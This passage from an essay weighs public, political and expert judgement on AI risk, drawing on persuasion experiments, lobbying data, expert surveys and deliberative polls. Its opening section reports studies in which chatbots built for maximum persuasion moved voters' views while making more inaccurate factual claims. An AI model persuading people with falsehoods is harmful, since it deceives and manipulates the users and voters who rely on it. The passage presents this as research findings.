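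A version designed to be as persuasive as possible moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and by about 26 points if they had initially disagreed. In one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained when participants were contacted again a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that additional training for persuasion increased a chatbot's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. Chatbots were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. About 30% of the factual claims from the most persuasive version were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A campaign that wanted only to win would therefore have an incentive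 to use a less truthful chatbot.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., *Nature*, 2025) reports smaller effects in a US presidential election. In an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 vote, a chatbot that argued for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

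Neither experiment focused on AI policy. Most Americans had firm opinions about Trump by 2024, while opinions about how to regulate AI are newer and probably easier to change, so the larger effects in the British experiments may be the better guide to how much those opinions could move. An AI company also has a financial interest in what its chatbot tells people about regulation.

Few people use chatbots for political information, which limits the damage for now. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of US adults had done so. AP-NORC found that 10% had used AI, or planned to use it, to decide whom to vote for. If chatbots had moved all of the 8% by 16 points toward the same view, and 40% of that effect remained after a month, average national opinion would have shifted by about half a point. This estimate is probably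 too high, because people in experiments are paid to take part, while ordinary users can close the window when a chatbot starts to lecture them.

If 80% of adults used such a chatbot, the shift would be about five points. The effects of rival chatbots that argued for opposite views might cancel out. But if most people relied on a few systems that leaned the same way, the public would develop a shared bias that consulting more people would not correct.

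### Campaigns aimed at voters

AI companies and people with a stake in them also spent money to influence the 2026 midterm elections, on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network's backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it opposed a patchwork of state AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York's legislature. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

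Advertising of this kind usually changes few votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments. Their best estimate was that campaign contact had no effect, on average, on people's choice of candidate in general elections. They found more persuasion in primaries and votes on ballot measures, where people can't follow a party label. AI may resemble those cases, because many voters trust neither party on it.

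Researchers cannot measure the effect of AI super PACs just by counting how many of their preferred candidates won, because a group may back candidates who were going to win anyway. Its advertisements also might not mention AI at all. In 2024, most advertisements from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, did not mention cryptocurrency. Such spending can get a sympathetic candidate elected without changing what voters think about the technology.

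Campaigns for faster AI development also have to overcome considerable public scepticism. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of US adults supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. When Engagious tested an optimistic script about AI, participants did not believe many of its promises about health, food production and the economy. This test is weak evidence, because Engagious was looking for arguments for safety rules and may not have written the strongest opposing case.

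Campaigners can also use polls to persuade. Jain (2026), in *Four things I changed my mind on after a year of polling*, complains that interest groups dominate polling on political issues and often write biased questions and withhold unwelcome results. A misleading poll about AI could sway officials who want to follow public opinion, even if the public's views had not changed.

### Lobbying aimed at officials

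Officials are also open to pressure, and there are far fewer of them. A budget of $100 million is about 37 cents for each of the roughly 270 million US adults, but about $187,000 for each of the 535 members of Congress. Companies can lobby for much less than $100 million. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times its 2023 total.

Political donations can help people get meetings with officials. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman describe an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when the group revealed, in randomly chosen requests, that the people attending were donors. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's vote, and lobbyists can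 also give officials accurate information they would otherwise lack. But an official who mostly meets donors will hear a selective account of AI's risks.

Influencing people one at a time becomes much more expensive as the group grows. To win over a majority of a nine-member committee, a company needs to persuade only five people. It can't meet privately with half the electorate, so it has to use advertisements, news coverage or chatbots. Showing a finished advertisement to another million people costs relatively little, so the company can reach a large public fairly easily with a single message, which will tend to push everyone's errors in the same direction.

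Mass persuasion is easier to notice than private lobbying. Opponents can see a television advertisement and answer it, but they may never learn what a lobbyist told an official. Chatbots make mass persuasion harder to notice and answer, because each conversation is private and may contain different claims.

How much a company gains from lobbying officials or persuading the public depends on whose approval it needs. If both must agree before it can release a dangerous system, lobbying a few officials is not enough. If either can approve the release alone, the company only has to persuade whichever costs less to win over.

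## Whether specialists and officials are more reliable judges

Officials could judge AI badly even if nobody lobbied them, because they might reason no better than the people who elected them. Many political scientists have assumed that politicians make decisions more carefully than ordinary citizens. Researchers have tested this by giving both groups the same problems.

### Politicians and citizens in the same experiments

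*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments with serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and with representative samples of citizens. About 150 politicians took part in the first experiment and up to 382 in the others.

In the first scenario, a disease threatened a population, and participants chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. Half read about the options in terms of lives saved and half in terms of deaths, although the expected numbers were the same. In the second, a government loan scheme had returned less than planned, and participants voted on whether to put in another $100 million. The third offered a choice between $10 million for a community centre in six months and a larger sum after two years. The fourth offered two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and the other with 5%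 growth and a 5% deficit. The researchers varied which one they called the current plan. The study's *Supporting Materials* give the results.

| Result | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble after reading about lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| Chose the gamble after reading about deaths | 80% | 71% |
| Voted to put more money into the loan scheme | 84% | 71% |
| Average sum that made a two-year wait worthwhile | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |
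| Chose the plan that researchers called current | 67% | 64% |

Politicians and citizens both showed strong status quo bias. Calling the 3% plan the current one raised its support from 34% to 69% among politicians and from 40% to 68% among citizens. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians favor the status quo more than citizens do, but the overall difference of three points is within the margin of error. That difference comes mainly from Canada, where the figures were 76% for politicians and 60% for citizens. The Canadian sample also underrepresented Conservatives, who held 54% of the seats in the House of Commons but made up only 22% of the members interviewed in that round.

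The loan scheme produced the largest gap. Sheffer and colleagues attribute it to the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue something because of what one has already spent. But the scenario also said that officials expected to recover both the extra $100 million and the money still missing. Anyone who believed this had a good reason to vote yes, so the politicians may have trusted the officials more. If past losses had swayed people, a larger loss should have increased support, but support was slightly lower when the scheme was $200 million short than when it was $50 million short.

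Politicians did better in the experiment on waiting, where about 30% of them gave inconsistent answers, compared with half of the citizens. The politicians answered in face-to-face interviews, according to Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*, while the citizens answered online, so the gap may reflect attention more than ability. In three of the experiments, the researchers told some participants that they would have to answer publicly for their choice. This made no significant difference to the politicians overall, which is some evidence against the idea that accountability makes them reason more carefully.

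Joshua Kertzer's 2022 meta-analysis, *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compares 162 pairs of results in which researchers tried the same treatment on the public and on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. After Kertzer corrected for the number of comparisons, the two groups' responses differed significantly in only 19 pairs, or 12%. He also compared the groups' opinions on foreign policy between 1975 and 2018, and attributed many of the gaps to demographic differences rather than to expertise. The correlation between elite and public opinion ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic characteristics.

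Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that the result on experiments survived most of their checks but might mean less than it seems to. Of the 139 treatments they considered relevant, only 28 had a significant effect on the public and 30 on elites. An experiment that changes nobody's answers is weak evidence of whether two groups respond alike. The public responded differently from elites to 19 of the 30 treatments that affected elites. That share is probably too high, because picking treatments with large measured effects on elites also picks some whose effects looked large by chance.

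Elites and the public seem more alike in tests of well-known psychological biases than in other tests. Guntermann and Lenz's figures imply that, before any correction for the number of comparisons, the two groups differed in 5 of 24 tests of such biases and 27 of 66 other tests. This weakens the claim that the public reasons worse than officials, but it also weakens one argument for including the public, because if both groups are equally attached to the status quo, neither will correct the other.

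Officials can also misjudge the public. The Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* describes how elites, like everyone else, overestimate how many people share their policy views. An official who sees no need to consult voters about AI because she thinks she already knows what they want may therefore be mistaken. Politicians also don't seem much more committed to democratic rules than the public. *Elitism versus Populism*, which reports experiments in the United States, found little difference between the two groups in undemocratic attitudes.

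None of these studies sampled the heads of AI companies, and none of the experiments described here was about AI. Company founders might do worse than politicians, since cautious people are less likely to start a risky business, but they might do better on questions about AI, which they know far more about. The evidence on politicians is therefore only a rough guide to how founders would do.

### How far specialists disagree

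In the 2022 forecasting tournament, people with similar expertise gave very different estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Most of the 29 AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, and two put it far lower. For extinction by 2030, the experts' highest estimate was roughly ten billion times their lowest. The superforecasters were no closer to agreement, and their highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate.

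Much of this spread makes no practical difference. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million and someone who puts it at one in a trillion would probably both be willing to continue building AI. But estimates of 0.1% and 50% could justify opposite policies, and both are within the range that AI experts commonly gave.

Expert opinions are so far apart that the "expert view" depends on how one summarises them. If nine experts say 0.1% and a tenth says 50%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 5%. If a minister relied on a single adviser, the estimate she got would depend mostly on which adviser she picked.

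Wide disagreement among specialists does not make them worse judges than the public. Their average estimate could still be accurate if their errors were independent and did not lean in one direction. But many specialists must be wrong by a large factor, whatever the true risk is, so a title or publication record is not enough reason to trust one person's estimate.

### A panel that saw catastrophe as close

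A more recent panel gave much higher probabilities of catastrophe in the near future. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years.

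The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments took no further precautions. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Even with practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments had produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030.

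Part of the gap comes from how each study defined catastrophe. In the tournament, it meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. In the Delphi study, it could be more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion (about $12.50 for each person alive), or severe damage to something like democracy or privacy. The Delphi definition makes the experts' 12.8% estimate for a catastrophe caused by false information less surprising, because it did not require a million deaths.

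The scale also had a gap between "severe" financial losses, which ended at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which began at $100 billion. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to choose a level that was too low or too high. Saeri and colleagues had originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already do more damage than that each year.

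Readers can easily miss how broad the definition is, because MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists the 18 catastrophic risks first among its findings and explains "catastrophic" further down. The Delphi figures look less extreme beside a forecast from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose experts also used a $100 billion threshold and gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050.

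The choice of experts probably raised the estimates as well. To qualify, people needed experience or publications in fields such as AI safety, governance or risk, so a researcher who had dismissed the dangers early and worked on something else was less likely to be eligible. Some participants nominated themselves through a public form. Experts rated the probability of harm only for risks in their areas of expertise, and people may choose to study a risk because it worries them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that their participants were not forecasters with a record of accuracy.

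Many of these estimates should be checkable by the end of 2030. The experts' probabilities add up to an expected total of at least 2.1 catastrophes from the 24 risks without further precautions, and at least 1.5 with cost-effective precautions. Correlation between the risks does not change these expected totals, but it makes zero catastrophes more likely. If none occurs, that will be evidence that the panel was too pessimistic, though weaker evidence than if the risks were independent.

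### Who becomes a specialist

Many people who build AI have a financial interest in thinking it safe, because they have well-paid jobs and own shares that would lose value if governments restricted the technology. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company that slows down to work on safety loses ground to its competitors, while most of the benefit goes to society. The experts in their study thought that AI developers and governments had the most responsibility for reducing the risks, but that AI's users and the wider public were the most vulnerable to them.

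People who study the dangers of AI also have an interest in the answer, because their funding and influence depend partly on others taking those dangers seriously. Many chose the field because they were already worried. At a summit for people who work on existential risks, 59 participants gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction by 2100, far above the 5% that AI researchers usually give to a similar question.

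Selection can bias a group even if every member is honest and has no money at stake. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 10%, and five equally able graduates estimate it at 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%. Their average is correct. The three with the lowest estimates join AI companies, and the two with the highest become safety researchers. The average is now 6% in the companies and 16% among the safety researchers. Each group's errors now lean in one direction, so recruiting more graduates in the same way would not average them out.

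A government could cancel much of this bias by consulting both groups, but only if it gave their views suitable weights. Companies may get too much weight because they can afford more lobbyists than safety researchers can. The public is not selected for its opinion of AI, so it does not have this bias, but it has others, such as a tendency to underestimate what AI can do.

Defenders of specialists can reply that a slightly biased person with information that nobody else has can easily be more accurate than an impartial person who has to guess. Staff at an AI company, for example, may know how an unreleased model behaved in tests, how often its safeguards failed and what the company plans to build next.

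This is a good argument for listening to insiders, but it doesn't justify listening only to them. Suppose insiders' estimates are on average 6 percentage points too low, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so their expected squared error is 36 + 4 = 40. Suppose also that the public's average estimate has no bias but a standard deviation of 10 points, for an expected squared error of 100. The insiders are much more accurate, but if the two groups' errors are independent, a weighted average that gives the public's estimate 29% of the weight reduces the expected squared error to about 29.

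The benefit nearly disappears if the public makes the same mistake, as it has often done about the speed of AI progress. If the public's estimates were also 6 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points, their expected squared error would still be 100, but the best weight to give them would fall to about 6%.

Insiders can also share what they know without being given the authority to decide. The law can require a company to report its test results to regulators or a citizens' panel without letting the company set the acceptable level of risk. Some results could help criminals, and a company may present its findings selectively. But when others can see the evidence, insiders' earlier access to it is a weaker reason to leave the decision to them.

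### Knowing a subject and forecasting it

Specialists' knowledge may also help them less with forecasting than one would expect. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They estimated the chances of events such as a change of government or a recession. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that these experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules.

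Experts were hardly more accurate in their own field than experts from other fields who answered the same questions, but students who had read only a short briefing did clearly worse than both groups. Some knowledge evidently helped, but a specialist's deeper knowledge added little. The graduates' poor scores in the 2022 tournament, which Tetlock helped to run, are consistent with the finding that some knowledge helps.

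How the experts thought mattered more than what they specialised in. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain events through one big idea, and foxes, who combine many ideas and are more willing to change their minds. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own field, perhaps because they knew enough to build a convincing story around their favourite theory. Someone who has spent years developing a single argument that AI will be safe, or that it will kill everyone, could be making the same mistake.

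Tetlock's experts were not forecasting technology. Subject knowledge may be more useful for that, since the AI experts in the 2022 tournament predicted AI progress less badly than the superforecasters did.

A forecast of catastrophe also depends on more than technical progress. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that companies will build an AI system capable of causing a disaster. If they do, she gives a 20% chance that its safeguards will fail, and if those fail, a 30% chance that governments will react too late. Her estimate of disaster is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 3%. Her training helps her with the first two numbers, but the third is a political forecast of the kind that Tetlock's experts made. If she were wrong about it by a factor of three, her final estimate would be off by the same factor.

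## What happens to public judgement after information and discussion

People who misjudge AI because they have never studied it might judge it better after a weekend of reading, questions and discussion. If this corrected most of the public's errors, the risk of public error would still be a reason not to decide AI policy by referendum or opinion poll, but a much weaker reason not to consult citizens who had studied the question first. Researchers have tried this kind of informed discussion with more than 3,000 people, though mostly about how AI products should behave rather than how dangerous AI is.

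### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the late 1980s, according to Democracy Technologies, a website about digital participation. Ordinary polls record opinions on issues that many respondents have hardly considered. Fishkin wanted to know what people would think if they had considered an issue carefully. His method has five steps.

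1. Researchers survey a representative sample and invite people to take part.
2. Participants read a briefing that gives arguments for and against each proposal. Outside advisers check it for balance.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small moderated groups and agree on questions for experts.
4. Experts with competing views answer the questions in front of all the groups.
5. Participants answer the original survey again.

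Opinions can also change for unrelated reasons, such as that week's news. A good design therefore includes a control group, whose members answer both surveys but don't take part in between. Researchers subtract the control group's change from the participants' change:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

In one poll, Americans rated the idea that chatbots should use people's past conversations without telling them, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The average rating fell from 5.11 to 4.15 among participants who discussed the issue, and from 5.14 to 4.77 in a control group that did not. Subtracting the control group's drop from the participants' gives an estimated effect of deliberation of about −0.6 points.

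### Four countries discuss chatbots

That poll was part of a forum that Meta ran with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 people in control groups. Participants spent a weekend discussing questions such as how humanlike chatbots should be and whether people should be free to have romantic relationships with them.

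They also took a short quiz before and after. The table shows the percentage who answered correctly.

| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to use AI chatbots | 40 → 45 | 40 → 45 | 60 → 63 | 69 → 76 |
| Challenges of using them | 23 → 26 | 31 → 43 | 33 → 47 | 51 → 63 |
| How they work | 38 → 37 | 44 → 49 | 41 → 47 | 30 → 37 |
| What hallucinations are | 25 → 33 | 40 → 60 | 29 → 46 | 34 → 50 |
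| What data language models train on | 23 → 27 | 28 → 41 | 13 → 21 | 20 → 24 |
| Average | 30 → 34 | 36 → 48 | 35 → 45 | 41 → 50 |

Participants learned something, but afterwards they still got about half the answers wrong or didn't know them. On questions with a single right answer, "don't know" answers fell as scores rose, so people were probably filling gaps in their knowledge more than giving up false beliefs. The briefing contained all the answers. The researchers compared participants with the control groups only on the policy proposals, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same quiz twice.

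Participants also became more positive about AI, which moved them closer to the views of AI specialists. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% in the United States, from 56% to 61% in Germany, from 66% to 75% in Spain and from 78% to 82% in Brazil. Their answers on particular claims moved towards specialists' views less consistently. Americans became more likely to agree that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data (57% before, 69% after), which is correct. But in Brazil, agreement that chatbots increase the spread of fake news fell from 41% to 32%, although AI researchers choose disinformation more often than any other harm. This fall was not statistically significant.

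The American participants were unusually familiar with AI. Before the event, 60% had used ChatGPT or something similar, while Pew found that only 33% of US adults had used chatbots in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the samples by age, gender and education, but the participants came from opt-in panels, and only 9.4% of the 16,344 people who answered the first survey took part. Many of the others may have been less interested in AI.

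Deliberation changed relatively few opinions about policy. The researchers found statistically significant effects in 30 of 144 comparisons (36 items in each of four countries), when chance alone would produce about seven. Only four of the 30 were in the United States. The largest effect was in Brazil, where support for using past conversations without telling people fell by 1.15 points relative to the control group. The largest effect in Germany was a 1.01-point rise, relative to the control group, in support for taking information mainly from national organisations, but just over half of that difference came from a fall in the control group's rating.

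People's answers changed only a little after a weekend of information. This suggests either that many first answers were already fairly well considered or that a weekend is too short to improve them.

### Later polls and who set their agendas

In October 2024, Meta ran another forum, on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part, and 1,033 others served as controls. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from Stanford CDDRL, which houses the lab, reports that participants' factual understanding improved, though they still found technical points such as hallucinations difficult. They became less likely to agree that AI would make people feel less lonely, whereas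 in 2023 agreement with almost the same claim had risen in Germany, Spain and the United States. Both changes could be improvements if the 2023 participants had been too pessimistic and the 2024 participants too optimistic, but changes in opinion cannot show whether they were.

In November 2025, six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, took part in a joint forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to such uses if a person had to approve the final step.

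Companies largely set the agenda of these forums. In 2023 Meta chose the countries, all of which had many Meta users. The joint forum dealt with questions the AI industry was already considering, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. Two other polls took their topics from public policy. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) asked Norwegians about using AI to help place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. Support for these uses rose after participants had learned about them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law. The poll had 254 participants and 340 controls, and covered the use of algorithms in work, housing and health care.

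The published topics of these polls do not include the chance of a catastrophe or whether companies should build more powerful AI. Most questions were about trade-offs, such as privacy against convenience, and measured something closer to people's tolerance for risk than their estimates of it. The results are good evidence that ordinary people can form considered preferences about AI, but weak evidence about whether discussion would make their estimates of its dangers more accurate.

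### An evening at Harvard

People at the March 2026 event at Harvard did answer survey questions about catastrophe. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares also wrote the study of the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. It covers the 89 of the roughly 180 people present who answered surveys both before and after.

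Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. Because the answers were ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, the median could jump 20 points when only a few people moved up a range.

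| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, people who knew the arguments well and people who didn't gave similar estimates. Afterwards, the less familiar group gave higher estimates, moving further from the experts. If they had simply been learning what others already knew, we would have expected their estimates to end up close to the experts'. However, there were only ten self-described experts, and only two of them changed their answers.

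Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates, though none had learned whether those estimates were right. A skilled speaker on the other side might have lowered the estimates by just as much, since persuasive chatbots can move people towards whichever view they argue for. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, by contrast, specialists and superforecasters hardly changed their estimates over four months of argument.

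The same caution applies to the Stanford polls, in which people became more favourable to AI. Researchers could test whether deliberation improves accuracy by asking participants and controls for forecasts that resolve within a year or two, then comparing the two groups' Brier scores.

### Group polarisation

The best-known objection to deliberation is that it can make people more extreme. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), Cass Sunstein argues that group members tend to end up with a stronger version of the view they leaned towards at the start. One reason is that they hear more arguments for the majority's view. If seven of ten people think AI is dangerous and all ten offer one argument for their own view, the group hears seven arguments on one side and three on the other. Another reason is that people move towards the majority's view because they want the group to think well of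 them.

Sunstein and two colleagues had liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs discuss a climate treaty and other issues in like-minded groups. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. The Harvard audience also moved further in the direction it already leaned. But newcomers and experts started with similar estimates and reacted differently, so Soares's arguments are a likelier explanation for the shift than the audience's initial lean.

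Deliberative polls have safeguards that the Colorado groups lacked. They mix people with different views, supply arguments for both sides, and let participants answer privately instead of agreeing on a verdict. In Meta's 2023 forum, a computer program moderated the discussion. It managed the queue to speak, prompted quiet people to talk, and intervened when someone was rude.

These safeguards may not remove the effect entirely. In Chang and colleagues' figures, deliberation had a statistically significant effect on 28 average ratings on the 0-to-10 scale. It pushed 20 of them further in the direction they already leaned, pulled five back towards the middle, and turned three from very slight support into opposition. Group polarisation predicts this pattern, but the pattern would also appear if the initial majority usually had the better arguments. Most of the effects were smaller than one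 point, so few participants can have become extremists.

Deliberation narrowed some differences between groups and widened others. In Spain, men had been 19 points more favourable than women to letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots, and this gap narrowed to 12 points. In Brazil, a 7-point gap between men and women over humanlike chatbots widened to 14. Views generally converged between people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't. Political divisions are a harder test, but in America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of more than 500 US voters, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most.

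### Who writes the briefing

Organisers can also steer participants through their choice of questions, experts and background material. For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) observed a citizens' panel on AI that met in Brussels over three weekends in 2024, and an earlier European panel on virtual worlds. They argue that the organisers framed both in ways that favoured existing policy and the interests of large technology companies. The panels' conclusions largely matched recent EU policy on investment and public–private partnerships, though Petit and Oleart accept that this is not a problem in itself. It is also hard to tell how much the framing contributed to those conclusions without a comparison panel that heard a different presentation.

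Meta's 2024 forum is open to a similar complaint. One of its guiding questions was how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", which assumes that they should. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* presents the results as broad support for "a vision for personalized AI". But participants in company forums sometimes oppose practices that could help a company improve its product. In 2023, opposition to using past conversations without telling people grew by between 11 and 16 points in every country. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) writes that Meta published the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit. Publication also lets critics check the company's interpretation.

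Even an honest briefing can make the majority less accurate while making each citizen more accurate, because everyone who reads it is exposed to the same errors. Suppose each of 1,001 citizens has a 52% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, independently of the others. Their majority is right about 90% of the time. They then all read a briefing that points to the right answer on 80% of questions. Each reader has a 75% chance of being right when the briefing points to the right answer and a 25% chance when it misleads them. Each citizen's overall chance of being right rises from 52% to 65%, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time, because it is wrong whenever the briefing is.

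Using several briefings would reduce this problem. If three teams independently wrote equally reliable briefings and each third of the citizens read a different one, the majority would be right about 90% of the time again. Organisers could also compare the three groups' conclusions to see how much they depended on who wrote the briefing.

### A few hundred people and everyone else

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that a small panel of citizens is a shortcut. As Petit and Oleart explain her view, it requires everyone else to defer blindly to a few randomly selected people, which is not self-government. Her objection is about legitimacy, but relying on a small panel also limits how much deliberation can improve accuracy. The rest of the public remains as uninformed as before, so the panel would not improve a referendum on AI unless voters paid attention to its conclusions.

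Bias in who agrees to take part is a bigger problem than the number of participants. A random sample of 393 people, the size of the American group in 2023, normally gives percentages within about five points of those the whole population would give under the same conditions.

One reply to Lafont is that a panel can advise without deciding. *Deliberative Mini-Publics as Political Decision Mechanism* reports a survey in which Norwegians tended to favour giving such panels moderate influence over a decision, and were more willing to let a referendum be decisive. If panels only advised, officials would have to choose between informed and uninformed opinion when the two differed. Before the 2023 forum, 34% of the American participants wanted chatbots to identify themselves as bots in every answer, and afterwards 19% did. A regulator that followed the informed view would have to explain to many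 people who had never heard the arguments why they would see fewer warnings than they wanted.

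## The record of public and expert judgement on earlier technologies and hazards

Unlike advanced AI, some older technologies and hazards have a partial record of the harm they did. Since the 1970s, psychologists have compared these records with what the public and experts believed.

### Why the public and experts rank hazards differently

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein describe a study in which three groups of lay people and a group of experts rated the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to motorcycles. The lay groups were members of the League of Women Voters, students, and members of a club for business and professional people. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk. The experts thought it much less risky, but rated X-rays, surgery and swimming as more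 dangerous than the lay groups did.

The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with between 0.50 and 0.62 for the lay groups (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009, *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*). Lay people seem to have considered more than deaths. All four groups also rated the hazards on nine characteristics, such as voluntariness, controllability, familiarity and dread. They described nuclear power similarly, as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and dreaded. The experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of these characteristics, but dread and lethality, together with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly.

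A person who calls nuclear power riskier than swimming may know that more people drown. On Slovic's account, the public would be warier of AI than specialists even if both groups expected the same number of deaths, because AI, like nuclear power, is unfamiliar, hard for individuals to control and difficult to opt out of. This would help explain why the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected fewer AI disasters than the experts did but was still less positive about AI.

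The public does not overrate every danger. Slovic (2012), in *The perception gap*, notes that people worry more than radiation experts about nuclear power and nuclear waste, but less about medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas.

### Whether the studies show that experts are more accurate

These results helped establish the view that experts judge risks more accurately than the public. *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence for this view. It also found little evidence that the groups judge risk differently at all, because the later studies had not separated the effect of expertise from social and demographic differences that also affect how people see risk.

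Only Slovic's study had checked both groups' judgements of danger against real death rates, and it had just 15 experts. Wright and colleagues doubt that anyone could be an expert on hazards as varied as mountain climbing, spray cans and nuclear power. They also object that the study asked about "risk" but compared the answers with deaths, a standard that lay people may not have been using. The instructions did mention the risk of dying across US society, which weakens this objection.

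A shortage of good studies doesn't show that the public is as accurate as experts, so the same three researchers ran their own test. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* (2002) compared life insurance underwriters' and university students' estimates of how often various conditions kill people. The underwriters did slightly better on several measures. Both groups put the conditions in roughly the right order, overestimated the chance of dying from them, and underestimated how much deadlier some were than others. Students may be better with numbers than the average adult, so the gap between underwriters and the whole public could be larger.

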